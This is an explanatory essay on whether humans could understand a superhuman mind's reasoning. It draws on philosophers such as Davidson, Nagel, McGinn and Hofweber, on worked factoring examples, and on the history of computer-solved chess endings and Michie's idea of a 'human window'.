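# Could humans understand the thinking of a superhuman intelligence?

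## What it means to understand someone else's reasoning

A superhuman intelligence is a mind that reasons better than any human across most subjects. It need not be a machine, though most people who write about it today are thinking of computers. Whether humans could understand how such a mind thinks is partly a philosophical question, about the limits of human thought, and partly a practical one. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, a paper about research that machines carry out by themselves, Krenn and Champion (2026) ask how people can keep understanding the solutions and ideas of AI systems that outdo them.

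According to the incomprehensibility view, humans could not understand some of a superhuman mind's reasoning even if someone explained it to them. The argument starts from the fact that minds differ in how much they can hold at once and in which ideas they can form at all. No amount of training will teach a dog what a prime number is, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were at the very top of the scale of possible minds.

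The opposing answer is the shared-knowledge view, that anyone who has the rules and domain knowledge a reasoner used can follow its reasoning. The argument is that reasoning consists of steps, each step has a justification, and a justification that holds for one reasoner holds for any other with the same rules and facts. A more intelligent reasoner would then be better at finding the steps, which is usually much harder than following them afterwards.

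People on the two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because "understand" can mean several different things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* cites the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's remark that uses of the word vary so much that it is hard to say which state of mind people mean.

### Predicting, checking, following and grasping

A simple arithmetic example shows how four of these achievements differ. Suppose a friend who is quick with numbers looks at 8,051 and says, after a few seconds, that it equals 83 × 97.

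*Checking* means confirming that a result is right, with or without seeing why. Here it takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051. Finding the factors takes a search. The simplest method is to divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), and since 83 is the twenty-third prime, twenty-two divisions fail before one divides evenly. A person can therefore check in seconds an answer that would have taken them several minutes to find, but they learn nothing about how the friend found it.

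*Following* a piece of reasoning means seeing that each step is justified. If the friend wrote down all twenty-three divisions, anyone who can divide could follow her and be certain that 83 divides 8,051 and that no smaller prime does. They would still have no idea why the number has the factors it does.

*Grasping* means seeing why a result holds, well enough to apply the idea to new cases without the full calculation. The number 8,051 lies just below 8,100, which is 90², and it falls short by 49, which is 7². So

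8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

This trick needs only school algebra, and someone who has seen it can use it on other numbers. They can rewrite 2,491 as 2,500 − 9 and factor it almost at once as 47 × 53, and they can factor 9,991 as 97 × 103 just as quickly. They can also tell that the trick will be slower when the two factors are further apart. The number 8,049 is only two smaller than 8,051, but it equals 3 × 2,683. Writing it as a difference of squares would mean trying every square from 90² up to 1,343², which is 1,254 attempts, while trial division finds the factor 3 on the second attempt.

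*Predicting* means saying in advance what a reasoner will do or conclude. If the friend has never made a mistake, an onlooker can predict with some confidence that she will name two numbers whose product is 8,051, even without following or grasping any of her reasoning. An onlooker who grasps the difference of squares may still be unable to predict whether she will use it on the next number or start dividing by primes.

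A person can even grasp why a result is true without following a proof of it. If a child cuts a 7-by-7 corner out of a 90-by-90 cardboard square, slices off the narrow strip beside the hole, and lays it along the end of what is left, the pieces make an 83-by-97 rectangle. The child can then see why 8,051, which is 90² − 7², equals 83 × 97 without ever having gone through the algebra. Following and checking are harder to separate, because someone who confirms every step has also confirmed the conclusion, at least when the steps are few enough that errors don't accumulate.

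As stated, the shared-knowledge view claims that humans could follow a superhuman intelligence's reasoning. It may well be true that nobody could predict the intelligence's next move, but that doesn't refute the claim. Nor does being able to check its answers show that humans can follow the reasoning that produced them.

### How chess programs choose moves, and what a rating measures

Much of the evidence on the question comes from chess, where the human and the machine work from the same short list of rules. A chess program combines search with evaluation. It searches by listing the legal moves in the current position, then the replies to each, and so on. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, two moves by each side already give 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences, so the program can rarely look ahead to the end of the game. It stops at some depth and evaluates the position with a formula or a neural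 network, which produces a number that reflects things like an extra rook or an exposed king. Then it works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself, and plays the move with the best guaranteed outcome. In practice, programs skip branches that cannot affect the choice, and they differ in how much they rely on search or evaluation. AlphaZero, which trained only on games against itself, looks at relatively few positions and relies heavily on its network. A human can follow any one branch of such a tree, but going through millions of them is impractical, and the number at the end of a branch doesn't explain why the position is good or bad.

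An Elo rating measures only a player's results. The difference between two players' ratings determines their expected scores, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as ½. A player who leads by D points has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), or about 0.76 for a lead of 200 and 0.91 for a lead of 400. After each game, a player's rating rises if they did better than expected and falls if they did worse. A spectator can therefore predict that a program rated far above the world champion will win a match without being able to predict any of its moves. Vinge's principle, that in a rich enough domain one cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do, applies to the moves rather than the result.

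### A test for grasping

Grasping is the hardest of the four to observe from outside. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) imagines an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. Scientists would find it enormously useful, but they would still want to understand how the predictions come about. To judge when they do, the paper uses a criterion from the philosophers of science Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005), who call a theory T intelligible to scientists if "they can recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". Someone who glances at 9,991 and expects it to factor easily, before working anything out, meets that criterion for the difference of squares.

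Krenn and colleagues favored this criterion because one can apply it by looking at what people can do. In their example, a computer discovers the best battery material ever found. The discovery could transform an industry, but it would not count as understanding unless chemists could use the underlying principle in other settings without the computer. In *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?*, De Haro and de Regt (2018) also emphasize ability. Their example is a student who, asked why the planet is warming, correctly answers "because of the greenhouse effect". The student knows the cause, but whether he understands depends on whether he can apply that knowledge and see what follows from it in particular cases.

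The criterion has limits, some of which its author has described. De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, treat it as a sufficient but not necessary condition, designed for quantitative theories like those of physics, and expect fields such as biology to need other tests. They also stress that intelligibility depends on the skills and background of the people using a theory. This matters for superhuman minds because a theory could be intelligible to one reasoner and opaque to another without being flawed. In mathematics, they draw a related distinction between proofs that show only that a theorem is true and proofs that also show why. The twenty-three divisions are a proof of the first kind, and the difference of squares is one of the second.

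On de Regt's full account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is free of contradiction. A review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises the more awkward objection that a just-so story, made up to fit the facts, seems able to meet all of these conditions. The same problem arises in arithmetic. The numbers 8,051, 2,491 and 9,991 all end in 1, and each is the product of one factor ending in 3 and another ending in 7. Since 3 × 7 is 21, a person might conclude that numbers ending in 1 always factor this way. That would feel exactly like understanding the reason, but the rule is wrong, because 1,891 is 31 × 61.

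### Why the feeling of understanding is weak evidence

Psychologists have measured how often that feeling misleads. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the best-known experiment, by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper or a can opener. After writing out, step by step, how four of these work, they rated their understanding lower than before. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. People may overestimate partly because they confuse two of the achievements above. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce what it does.

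The effect also occurs with explanations of machine reasoning. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues gave people explanations of an AI system's decisions that were meant to be easy to understand. The people felt that they understood the system but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) reports that participants rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher after learning that scientists understood it well, although they had learned nothing about the phenomenon itself. If hearing that experts understand something is enough to produce this feeling, a fluent explanation from a mind believed to be superhuman would probably produce it strongly. People's claims to have understood such a mind are therefore weak evidence until they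 have used the idea on a case that the explanation did not cover.

### Three causes of failure

People fail to understand a piece of reasoning for different reasons, and the two views disagree about only some of them.

The mildest cause of failing to understand someone's reasoning is a knowledge gap, which can be closed by teaching the missing facts or concepts. A ten-year-old who cannot see why 8,051 splits into 83 and 97 has probably never met the rule that a² − b² equals (a − b)(a + b), and could learn it in an hour. A superhuman mind might use mathematics that would take a human ten years to learn. The shared-knowledge view allows that such gaps exist and could be very wide, because it only concerns people who already have the relevant knowledge.

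A capacity gap is a failure to understand reasoning because it is too long or too large for human time and memory. For example, a person could check by hand that two 300-digit primes multiply to a given number, which would take 90,000 single-digit multiplications (25 hours at one a second) and many additions. But to follow a search for those primes by trial division, they would have to read through a list of divisions whose length is itself a number with nearly 300 digits. A schoolchild could follow each step, but no human could ever finish the list. Krenn and Champion describe this kind of limit when they write that restricted memory and speed push people towards simplified models, and that a system with other resources could build models outside human reach.

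Someone who holds the shared-knowledge view can admit capacity gaps too, but then "anyone can follow it" means that anyone could follow it given enough time and paper, and some reasoning would take longer than a lifetime. A critic may fairly say that such reasoning is incomprehensible in the sense that matters to people living alongside the machine. The usual hope is that a shorter route exists. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's theory that understanding is a kind of information compression. The difference of squares fits this theory well, because one line replaces twenty-three divisions and also the divisions for many other numbers. But nothing guarantees that every long calculation has a one-line reason behind it.

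In the severe case, called cognitive closure, a mind can never form the concepts that some truth requires. A standard example is a dog, which could not understand prime numbers even with more time, better notes or a shorter proof. The shared-knowledge view must deny that humans are limited in this way, at least for any reasoning a superhuman mind could lay out in steps. If some steps rest on concepts that no human can acquire, then no human can meet the condition "anyone who has the rules and domain knowledge", and the view is only vacuously true.

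Closure is hard to distinguish from an ordinary knowledge gap by observation alone. A child who has not yet learned algebra and a creature that could never learn it would both fail an algebra test. The obvious way to tell them apart is to try teaching them. Success shows that the pupil only lacked knowledge, but failure is inconclusive because the lesson may have been bad or too short.

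## Philosophers on thoughts humans could not have, from 1974

Failing to teach someone an idea can never prove cognitive closure, meaning that they could not possibly understand it, so philosophers have had to argue about closure in other ways. The most ambitious optimistic argument came from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that a way of thinking wholly beyond human interpretation is not a coherent idea. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) attacks conceptual relativism, the doctrine that people in different cultures or scientific eras organize experience with concepts that have no counterparts in each other's languages. The paper is not about superior minds. Davidson noticed that supporters of conceptual relativism tend to undermine it. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that nobody could calibrate Hopi with English, and then explained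 in English what Hopi sentences mean.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson begins by proposing that two people have different conceptual schemes only if translation between their languages fails. Whether a wholly alien scheme is possible then depends on whether there could be a language that humans could not translate any significant part of.

Davidson believes that any evidence that humans cannot interpret a creature's noises is also evidence that the noises are not language. This would quickly rule out a language humans could not interpret, but he thinks that simply laying it down as a definition would prove nothing. So he asks what, apart from being translatable, could make something a language. He finds two answers in the writers he is criticizing, that a language organizes the world (or our experience of it) or that it fits the world.

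Davidson argues that the first answer fails because a person can only organize something that has parts. Someone can organize a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts, but would be baffled if told to organize the closet itself and leave them alone. An alien language that organized the world would therefore have to deal with separate objects and events. Davidson sees no way to pick these out except by the principles we already use, and a language that sorted the same things would be very similar to ours.

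A theory that fits all possible evidence is a true theory, so an alien scheme that fit the evidence would be a body of sentences that is, in Davidson's words, "largely true but not translatable". Davidson assesses this idea using the logician Alfred Tarski's test for any theory of truth for a language. The theory must yield, for each sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", in which the second half translates the sentence into the language of the theory. Davidson takes this test to capture our best intuition about truth. If he is right, we can't understand truth in a language apart from translation into a language we know, so we can't make sense of "true but not translatable".

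Someone might argue for an untranslatable language by stages. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but the differences add up so that no English speaker can translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating at all. If the Saturnian told us so, we would wonder whether we had translated that claim correctly. This seems to me the least convincing step in his argument. If the Saturnians had been reliable on everything we could check, and their trade with Pluto went smoothly, we would have ordinary evidence that they understood the Plutonians.

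Davidson then turns to languages that we can partly translate. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl (a similar kind of sailing boat), we usually conclude that he uses the word differently, not that he cannot see where the mast is. We can work out what people mean only by assuming that most of what they believe is true. Davidson calls this charity and says that interpreters have no choice about it. When a disagreement remains, we are not forced to attribute it to different concepts rather than different opinions. He concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from our own.

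### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality could contain things humans could never conceive of. He regards the opposite view as a form of idealism, because it makes what exists depend on what minds like ours can think. The essay *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* states this idealist view as the conceivability thesis: necessarily, if something exists, someone who counts as one of us could conceive that it exists. "One of us" means anyone whose mental capacities are not significantly above or below Nagel's own.

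Nagel asks us to imagine a species whose members have a permanent mental age of nine. We can translate their language, and they know a good deal about their surroundings, but they can never understand the general theory of relativity. One of their philosophers could argue, as Davidson did, that talk of truths that no one can conceive of is empty. He would be wrong, since we know some of the truths he is missing. He would be just as wrong if no one with an adult mind had ever existed. Nagel argues that humans could be in the same position, whether or not any higher beings exist.

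This seems to me to work as an argument against the conceivability thesis. Whether it works against Davidson depends on which of his conclusions is at issue. Suppose a nine-year-old Davidson concluded that nothing wholly untranslatable is a language. Adults would not be a counterexample, because his people could translate what adults say about lunch and the weather. But he would be wrong to add that his people could never have reason to think that adults had concepts they lacked. If adults kept predicting eclipses to the minute, and explained how in sentences that no nine-year-old could translate, his people would have excellent reason to think that those sentences meant something and that adults had concepts they lacked.

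Davidson had set this kind of case aside, saying in a parenthesis early in his paper that he would neglect asymmetries, where speakers of one language can translate another but not the reverse. Adults and nine-year-olds are asymmetrical in this way, and a superhuman mind and humans presumably would be too.

The weaker point in Nagel's analogy is his assumption that the nine-year-olds suffer from closure. Perhaps they are only slow and forgetful, and could work through relativity in ten thousand small steps with good notes. In that case they have a capacity gap. Nagel can stipulate that their limit is permanent, but this shows only that closure is conceivable, not that any creature with a language as rich as ours has it. The physicist David Deutsch later denied that any does.

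### From animal limits to human ones

The positive case for closure starts from biology. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which systematically elude them. The distinction fits his theory that children can learn their first language because the human language faculty is set up for languages of a particular type, and that the same set-up makes other possible languages unlearnable. Chomsky suggested that thought in general might work this way, so that the faculties that make humans good at some intellectual tasks make them poor at others. Jerry Fodor, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), called this condition epistemic boundedness. He reasoned that as long as a mind's structure limits which concepts it can form, there will be thoughts it cannot think.

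McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, turned this idea into the best-known argument for closure. He calls a type of mind closed to a property or theory that it cannot grasp, though it may be open to others. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and humans can grasp things that monkeys cannot, such as the electron, which is real regardless. McGinn argues that human minds are also products of evolution, so it would be surprising if they alone had no gaps.

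Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, treats this as no more than an argument from analogy. He compares it to the philosopher Thomas Reid's suggestion that other planets might have life because some of them, like Earth, have moons and receive light from the sun. Such an argument can make a hypothesis worth taking seriously, but this one does not show which truths humans cannot reach or whether anything else can reach them.

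McGinn also describes an imaginary mind that works the way David Hume thought human minds work, in which every idea copies something the mind has perceived. Such a mind could never form the concept of a molecule. It could notice that heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure and wonder why, but it could never understand the answer. So a mind can know that something needs explaining even if it cannot understand the explanation.

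McGinn thinks humans are in this position with consciousness. He holds that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, must explain how brains produce experience. Introspection shows us the experience but not how it depends on the brain. We perceive things in space, and he cannot conceive of any spatial property that would make the connection between brain and experience intelligible. He argues that we cannot infer P either, though physicists have inferred many things nobody can see. In his view, inference from physical data leads only to whatever explains those data, and scientists never need consciousness, or P, to explain why a neuron fires.

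Each step is open to dispute, especially the last. Neuroscientists use people's reports of their experiences as well as brain data, and they want a theory that explains how the two are related. McGinn would presumably reply that pairing the two kinds of data does not supply the missing concept, but that reply is no longer about what physical data can explain.

He doesn't think P is complicated. Consciousness appeared early in evolution, and the theory that explains it may well be simpler than theories humans already have. He attributes the difficulty to the type of problem rather than its size. In his London Review of Books review, *Too hard for our kind of mind*, Fodor summed up the thesis by saying that we are either not smart enough or "smart in the wrong way".

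### Can a mind ask a question whose answer it could never understand?

Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel both argued that the analogy with animals fails because humans wonder about consciousness, while monkeys do not wonder about electrons. Kriegel, in *The New Mysterianism and the Thesis of Cognitive Closure* (2003), based his argument on the logic of questions. Someone who understands the question "What is John's weight?" need not know the weight, but must know that "150 pounds" would be an answer and that "yes" would not. Bevandić (2017), in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, explains that for Kriegel, the set of possible answers defines a question. Kriegel treats problems as questions and solutions as answers, so he concludes that anyone who fully understands a problem can conceive of its possible solutions, including the right one. Rats are not a counterexample, because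 they understand neither the problems of trigonometry nor the solutions.

Dennett made a similar point with the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. One of its books must state the solution to the problem of free will better than any other book of under 500 pages written in short, grammatical English sentences. If humans can understand all such sentences, Dennett asked, couldn't they understand that book? Perhaps they could, but even the best book of that kind might not state the solution well. The best account of relativity in a nine-year-old's vocabulary would leave out most of the theory. A reader can also understand every sentence in a long book and still lose track of the argument.

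Kriegel's argument works well for questions whose answers have a known form, such as a weight, but less well for questions about why something happens. The Humean mind that asks why heated gas pushes harder on its container knows that the answer should begin with "because", and it can reject some bad answers. But it cannot survey the possible answers, since one of them involves molecules, which it cannot conceive of. Kriegel could say that it does not *fully* understand its own question. McGinn accepts something close to this in *Interrogative Closure*, where he distinguishes minds that cannot ask a question in any form from minds that can ask it only obscurely and inaccurately. If a mind can ask a question in this limited way and still never be able to understand the answer, then the fact that humans ask about consciousness is little evidence that they could understand the answer.

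Demircioglu replies that a person needs very little to understand a question about a property. Someone who knows only the name "space-time" can still ask about space-time by asking what physicists mean by the word. Many philosophers believe that humans can never know what it is like to be a bat, yet they think they understand the question. Demircioglu also distinguishes linguistic closure, which results from being unable to understand questions, from non-linguistic closure, which does not depend on that inability. Dennett himself allows that chimpanzees grasp things dogs cannot, although neither animal can put a question into words. If something other than language explains that difference, humans may have limits of the same kind despite having language.

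The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Demircioglu points out that Kriegel doubted that any evolved mind could be immune to every form of principled ignorance. So even if Kriegel is right about the problems humans can formulate, there may be others they cannot formulate.

### Equations without pictures, and tools for thinking

Another reply grants that humans might never find the true theory of consciousness intelligible, but denies that this would put the theory out of reach. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) distinguish representational closure, where no human could ever produce the true theory, from psychological closure, where humans might have the theory but could never get an intuitive sense of it. Their main example is quantum superposition, in which a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever be able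 to picture that, but physicists still use Schrödinger's equation to describe correctly how particles behave. People can also have an excellent intuitive sense of a false theory, as astronomers did for centuries with Ptolemy's system, in which the sun goes round the earth.

Having an intuitive sense of a theory, as Vlerick and Boudry mean it, is different from grasping it. A physicist who cannot picture superposition may still see at once that a thinner barrier will let more particles tunnel through. Quantum mechanics is intelligible to her by de Regt's criterion, so psychological closure is a milder limit than the term suggests.

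Vlerick and Boudry complain that McGinn offers only psychological evidence, such as his descriptions of spinning heads and "bizarre ontologies". That is fair to the passages they quote from his 1993 book, but less fair to the 1989 paper, where he argues from how humans form concepts. He claims that humans could never form the concept of P themselves, but he thinks they would no longer be puzzled if God gave it to them. At a crucial point, however, he invites readers to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. A failure of imagination is the kind of evidence that Vlerick and Boudry distrust. They acknowledge that their answer to McGinn's argument does not show that human minds can understand everything.

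A defender of closure could also answer that the lack of an intuitive grasp is a large part of the problem of consciousness. Equations that only predicted which experience comes with a brain state would not satisfy someone who wants to see *why* the state comes with an experience.

In a later paper, Boudry and his co-authors compare bare brains with "scaffolded" ones, which get help from outside the head. Written notes extend memory, notation makes long calculations manageable, and detectors register radiation that no eye can see. People can combine such aids in endless ways. Boudry and his co-authors therefore put the burden of proof on "mysterians", who share McGinn's view, to show for each alleged mystery that no possible combination of aids would bring humans any closer to a solution.

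Nobody could meet that standard, because it would require surveying all possible tools. It would be equally hard to show that some combination of tools exists for every truth. It also matters which limitation the tools are supposed to overcome. McGinn (2021), in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, distinguishes lacking the concept of a thing from having no perceptual contact with it. Instruments clearly help with contact. It is less clear whether notation can supply a missing concept, though it sometimes seems to have done so. Sixteenth-century mathematicians, for example, calculated with square roots of negative numbers long before anyone had a good account of what those roots were.

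Another difficulty is that if the tool is itself a superhuman machine, the human and the machine might together have a perfectly accurate theory that the human doesn't understand at all.

### Hofweber on facts that nobody could state

Thomas Hofweber rejects closure with an argument about language rather than the brain. In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2017), he argues that there are no facts humans are in principle unable to state. The argument depends on how words like "something" work. In "something is in the fridge", the word concerns the objects that make up the world. In "something she told me is true", Hofweber thinks it only abbreviates a very long list: she told me that it is raining and it is raining, or she told me that the shop is shut and the shop is shut, and so on through everything the speaker's language can express.

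If talk about facts works in the second way, then "there is a fact that no human can state" is also shorthand for a list of claims. Each has the form "p, but no human can state that p", with a sentence of our own language in place of p. But anyone who fills in the sentence has stated the fact that supposedly no human can state. Every claim on the list is therefore false, and so is the original claim.

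Nagel's nine-year-olds are also a problem for Hofweber's argument. One of them could give the same argument word for word, go through everything his language can express without finding an exception, and still know nothing of relativity. Hofweber can point out that we can name a fact the nine-year-old is missing, whereas nobody can name one that we are missing. But we should expect that whether or not such facts exist. The argument then depends on whether Hofweber is right about what people mean when they say "there is a fact". If a speaker can use those words to talk about all of reality, including any parts the speaker's language cannot describe, Hofweber's conclusion doesn't follow.

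### What would follow about a superhuman mind

If Davidson is right, it makes no sense to claim that a machine has a language humans could not interpret at all. A more realistic superhuman mind would discuss the weather in plain English but do mathematics in terms nobody could translate. Davidson's argument against total failure does not rule this out, because he accepts that local breakdowns in translation make sense when most translation succeeds. Nagel's argument, if it works, shows that there could be truths beyond human conception, but not that a more intelligent mind would reach them.

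In a footnote, McGinn writes that however large their frontal lobes become, our descendants will still be unable to solve the mind-body problem as long as they form their concepts from perception and introspection. On his account, a mind like ours but much cleverer would have no solution to explain to us, while a different kind of mind might find one easily even if it was no more intelligent than we are. McGinn suggests that such a mind would have to think about brains and experiences the way humans think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection.

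The replies would give humans some access to a superhuman mind's results. If Kriegel is right, people who fully understood a question could also understand the machine's answer to it, although the machine might ask questions that no human could formulate. Under Vlerick and Boudry's distinction, people could write down the machine's theories and use them to make correct predictions even if nobody found the theories intuitive. If Hofweber is right, humans could in principle state each fact the machine knew in a sentence of their own language, but the sentence might be too long for anyone to read, which would be a capacity gap. Even a short sentence might give only a conclusion without the reasoning behind it, just as a schoolchild can state Fermat's Last Theorem although few mathematicians can follow the proof.

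## Chess endings solved by computer, from 1977

Chess players have had to deal with correct but unexplained conclusions since 1977. That year, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories came to a computing congress in Toronto with a program that perfectly played endings with a king and queen against a king and rook. It looked up its moves in a tablebase, a computed table that gives the perfect result and best moves for every position with a few pieces. This one covered about four million positions.

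### Working backwards from checkmate

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, called Thompson's approach the ultimate in "hammer and tongs" methods. Michie (1985) explained in *Human Window on the World* that the computer works backwards from positions where the game is decided, because Black is in checkmate or White has safely captured the rook. It then finds every position where White is to move and can reach a decided position in one move, and labels these wins in one.

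Next the program finds the positions where Black is to move and every legal move leads to a position that already has a label. Black is lost in all of these. The program then finds the positions from which White can reach one of the newly lost ones, labels them as wins in two, and repeats the process until a pass finds nothing new. White cannot force a win from any position that still has no label.

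Each label depends only on earlier labels, so the table amounts to a proof, and its answers are correct unless the program has a bug. Anyone who knows the rules could check an entry by listing the legal moves and looking up the positions they lead to. Checking four million entries at a minute each would take about 23 years of eight-hour days. Someone who did this would have followed the whole proof that the hardest queen-against-rook positions take 31 moves to win, but would not understand why the number is 31 rather than 20 or 50.

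### Experts against the tables

Before 1977, masters expected to win queen against rook against any human opponent. At Toronto, former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and Canadian champion Lawrence Day played the queen's side against Thompson's table. According to Michie, quoted in van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, they tried many times and could not win. They then wanted to ask what the key ideas of the defense were, but they could not get an answer from Thompson or the program, because the table contained only moves.

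Walter Browne, an American grandmaster, tried this ending the following year against Belle, Thompson's chess computer. Haworth (2003), in *Reference fallible endgame play*, compares every move of his two games with the table. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. This ending has no pawns, so Browne had fifty moves to capture the rook or give mate. He started 31 moves from a win, the maximum for this ending, so he had 19 moves to spare.

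In the first game, on 19 December 1978, Browne wasted 27 moves. His worst stretch was from move 17 to move 22, when six inaccurate moves in a row took him from 16 moves away from winning to 20. By move 33 he needed 18 more moves but had only 17 left, and the game ended in a draw on move 45. He then prepared again, using the computer's analysis of that game. On 30 December he started from a different position of the same difficulty, wasted exactly 19 moves, and captured the rook on move 50.

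Haworth points out a recurring pattern in the second game. On move 34, and then every third move until move 46, Browne reached the same arrangement of all four pieces, one row further down the board each time. He got from each to the next with two queen checks and a king move, until Black's rook ran out of room at the edge. He seems to have grasped one idea, since he used it in position after position. Perfect play, according to the table, would have broken the pattern on moves 35 and 44, and keeping to it added three moves in all, but he still won.

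There is less evidence that Browne had improved overall. Haworth modeled players who choose moves at random, with more competent players favoring better moves more strongly. He then worked out which of these players would have been most likely to play as Browne did, and found a similar level of competence in both games. Luck may have mattered too. When several defenses were equally long, Belle apparently picked one at random. Haworth estimates that picking the defense hardest for a fallible opponent would have gained Belle about a quarter of a move on average. Browne had no moves to spare, so that might have been enough for a second draw.

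In *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, Jansen (1992) studied how people play queen against rook and wrote a program that used a table but chose its defenses with human weaknesses in mind. His subjects made larger errors on average against it than against an ordinary table program. How hard people find a position therefore depends on more than the number of moves to the win.

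Experts were wrong about the ending of two bishops against a knight. They believed that the side with the knight could draw by reaching a defensive position that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published in the nineteenth century. In 1972 John Roycroft, the British founder of the endgame magazine EG, showed that the side with the bishops could force the defender out of this position, but he left open whether the defender could set it up again in another corner. Belle's table resolved the question in 1983. EG reported that the bishops win in all but a few exceptional positions, and that the win can take up to 66 moves.

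Roycroft went on to study this ending at length, using the table as his oracle, and published *Expert Against Oracle* in 1988. He could look up a perfect move for any position and test any rule of thumb against the table, which no earlier student of the ending could do, but he had to come up with the rules himself. His work did not turn the ending into a short recipe like the one beginners learn for king and rook against king.

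The Spectator's *Brace of bishops*, a 1991 chess column, describes the help a perfect endgame program gave. After each turn, the program printed how many moves the human had advanced towards the goal or, more often, strayed from it. A learner who is told they have strayed knows that the last move was bad, but has to guess why.

It is easy to guess an explanation. In a game between Leonid Shamkovich and Heinz Wirthensohn, White had a queen and a pawn against a queen. Shamkovich and another grandmaster, Pal Benko, both praised a queen move that, according to Belle, threw away the win. An annotator on ChessBase calls the move ridiculous because the queen had more scope where it was, and says any of three king moves would have kept the win. This explanation may be right, but if Belle had shown that the queen move kept the win, annotators would surely have found reasons for that too. The explanation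 would count for more if it helped people choose the right move in similar positions.

### Michie's human window

Michie called what was missing at Toronto a "conceptual interface". Van Emden and Vellino explain his idea by comparing two extreme ways to program queen against rook. One program contains only the rules of chess and searches to the end of the game. People can understand it, but they can't carry it out, because their short-term memory fails after a few layers of moves and replies. The other program is the table. People could easily carry it out by looking up moves in a printed copy, as they would look up numbers in a telephone directory, but they would not understand why any of the moves were good.

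Other programs combine some stored knowledge with some calculation. They might sort positions into classes, with a rule for each. Or they might divide the ending into stages, each with a goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, so that they need only a short search to reach the next goal. Michie used the term "human window" for the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out.

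Michie thought the window mattered far beyond chess. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its human operators to step in if something went wrong. The operators could not understand what the mill was doing. At first they were tempted to interfere when the computer was running it well, and after they learned to stand back, they failed to interfere when they should have. Michie concluded that people cannot supervise a program written only for performance, and he used chess endings to study how to write programs that people can supervise.

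Michie (1982) compared three ways for a computer to classify chess positions in a difficult task:

| Method | Time (milliseconds) | Memory (thousands of words) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 7.67 | 2.1 |
| Look-up table | 1.12 | 67.7 |
| Decision tree built by a machine | 0.96 | 2.5 |

A decision tree is a series of tests in which each result determines the next test. This one was the fastest of the three and needed only slightly more memory than the search. A program can therefore avoid both extremes without losing speed. People may still be unable to use the result, because a small, fast tree may test features in an order that makes no sense to a chess player.

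*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes Michie's work from 1986 to 1988 on getting machines to form usable concepts. The project's subjects included chess endings, and its methods included inverse resolution, which Michie's former student Stephen Muggleton helped to develop. In the same period, Michie proposed a demanding standard for learning programs. An "ultra-strong" learner would have to teach people what it had learned, so that they did better at the task than if they had only studied the same examples.

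Thirty years later, Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues tested people against this standard in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). Participants could not work out a relation in an invented branch of chemistry from examples, but they could apply it correctly after reading a rule that a program had learned from examples. The paper also found that how well people understood a rule depended on both its complexity and whether it contained a concept that the program had invented and left without a meaningful name.

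In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (2021), Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues studied simple two-player games and proposed limits on how complex a machine's rule can be if it is to help people. Compared with participants who learned by themselves, those given a rule within the limits played significantly better, and those given a rule outside the limits played significantly worse, even though the rule was correct. The rules in both studies were tiny compared with what anyone would need for two bishops against a knight, so the studies are better evidence that the window exists than that difficult chess endings have explanations inside it.

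### Are the longest wins explicable?

Tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion in all. A person who spent a minute on each would need over 700 million years. The longest forced mate among them takes 549 moves, and partial searches of positions with eight pieces have found longer wins.

The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé, a strong amateur player, wrote the best-known description of such play. In *Stiller's Monsters* he discusses an earlier record, a 262-move win with six pieces that the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found. Krabbé thought a grandmaster would be no better at an ending like this than someone who had learned chess the day before. White's pieces wander for hundreds of moves with no progress a human can see, although each move brings the win closer.

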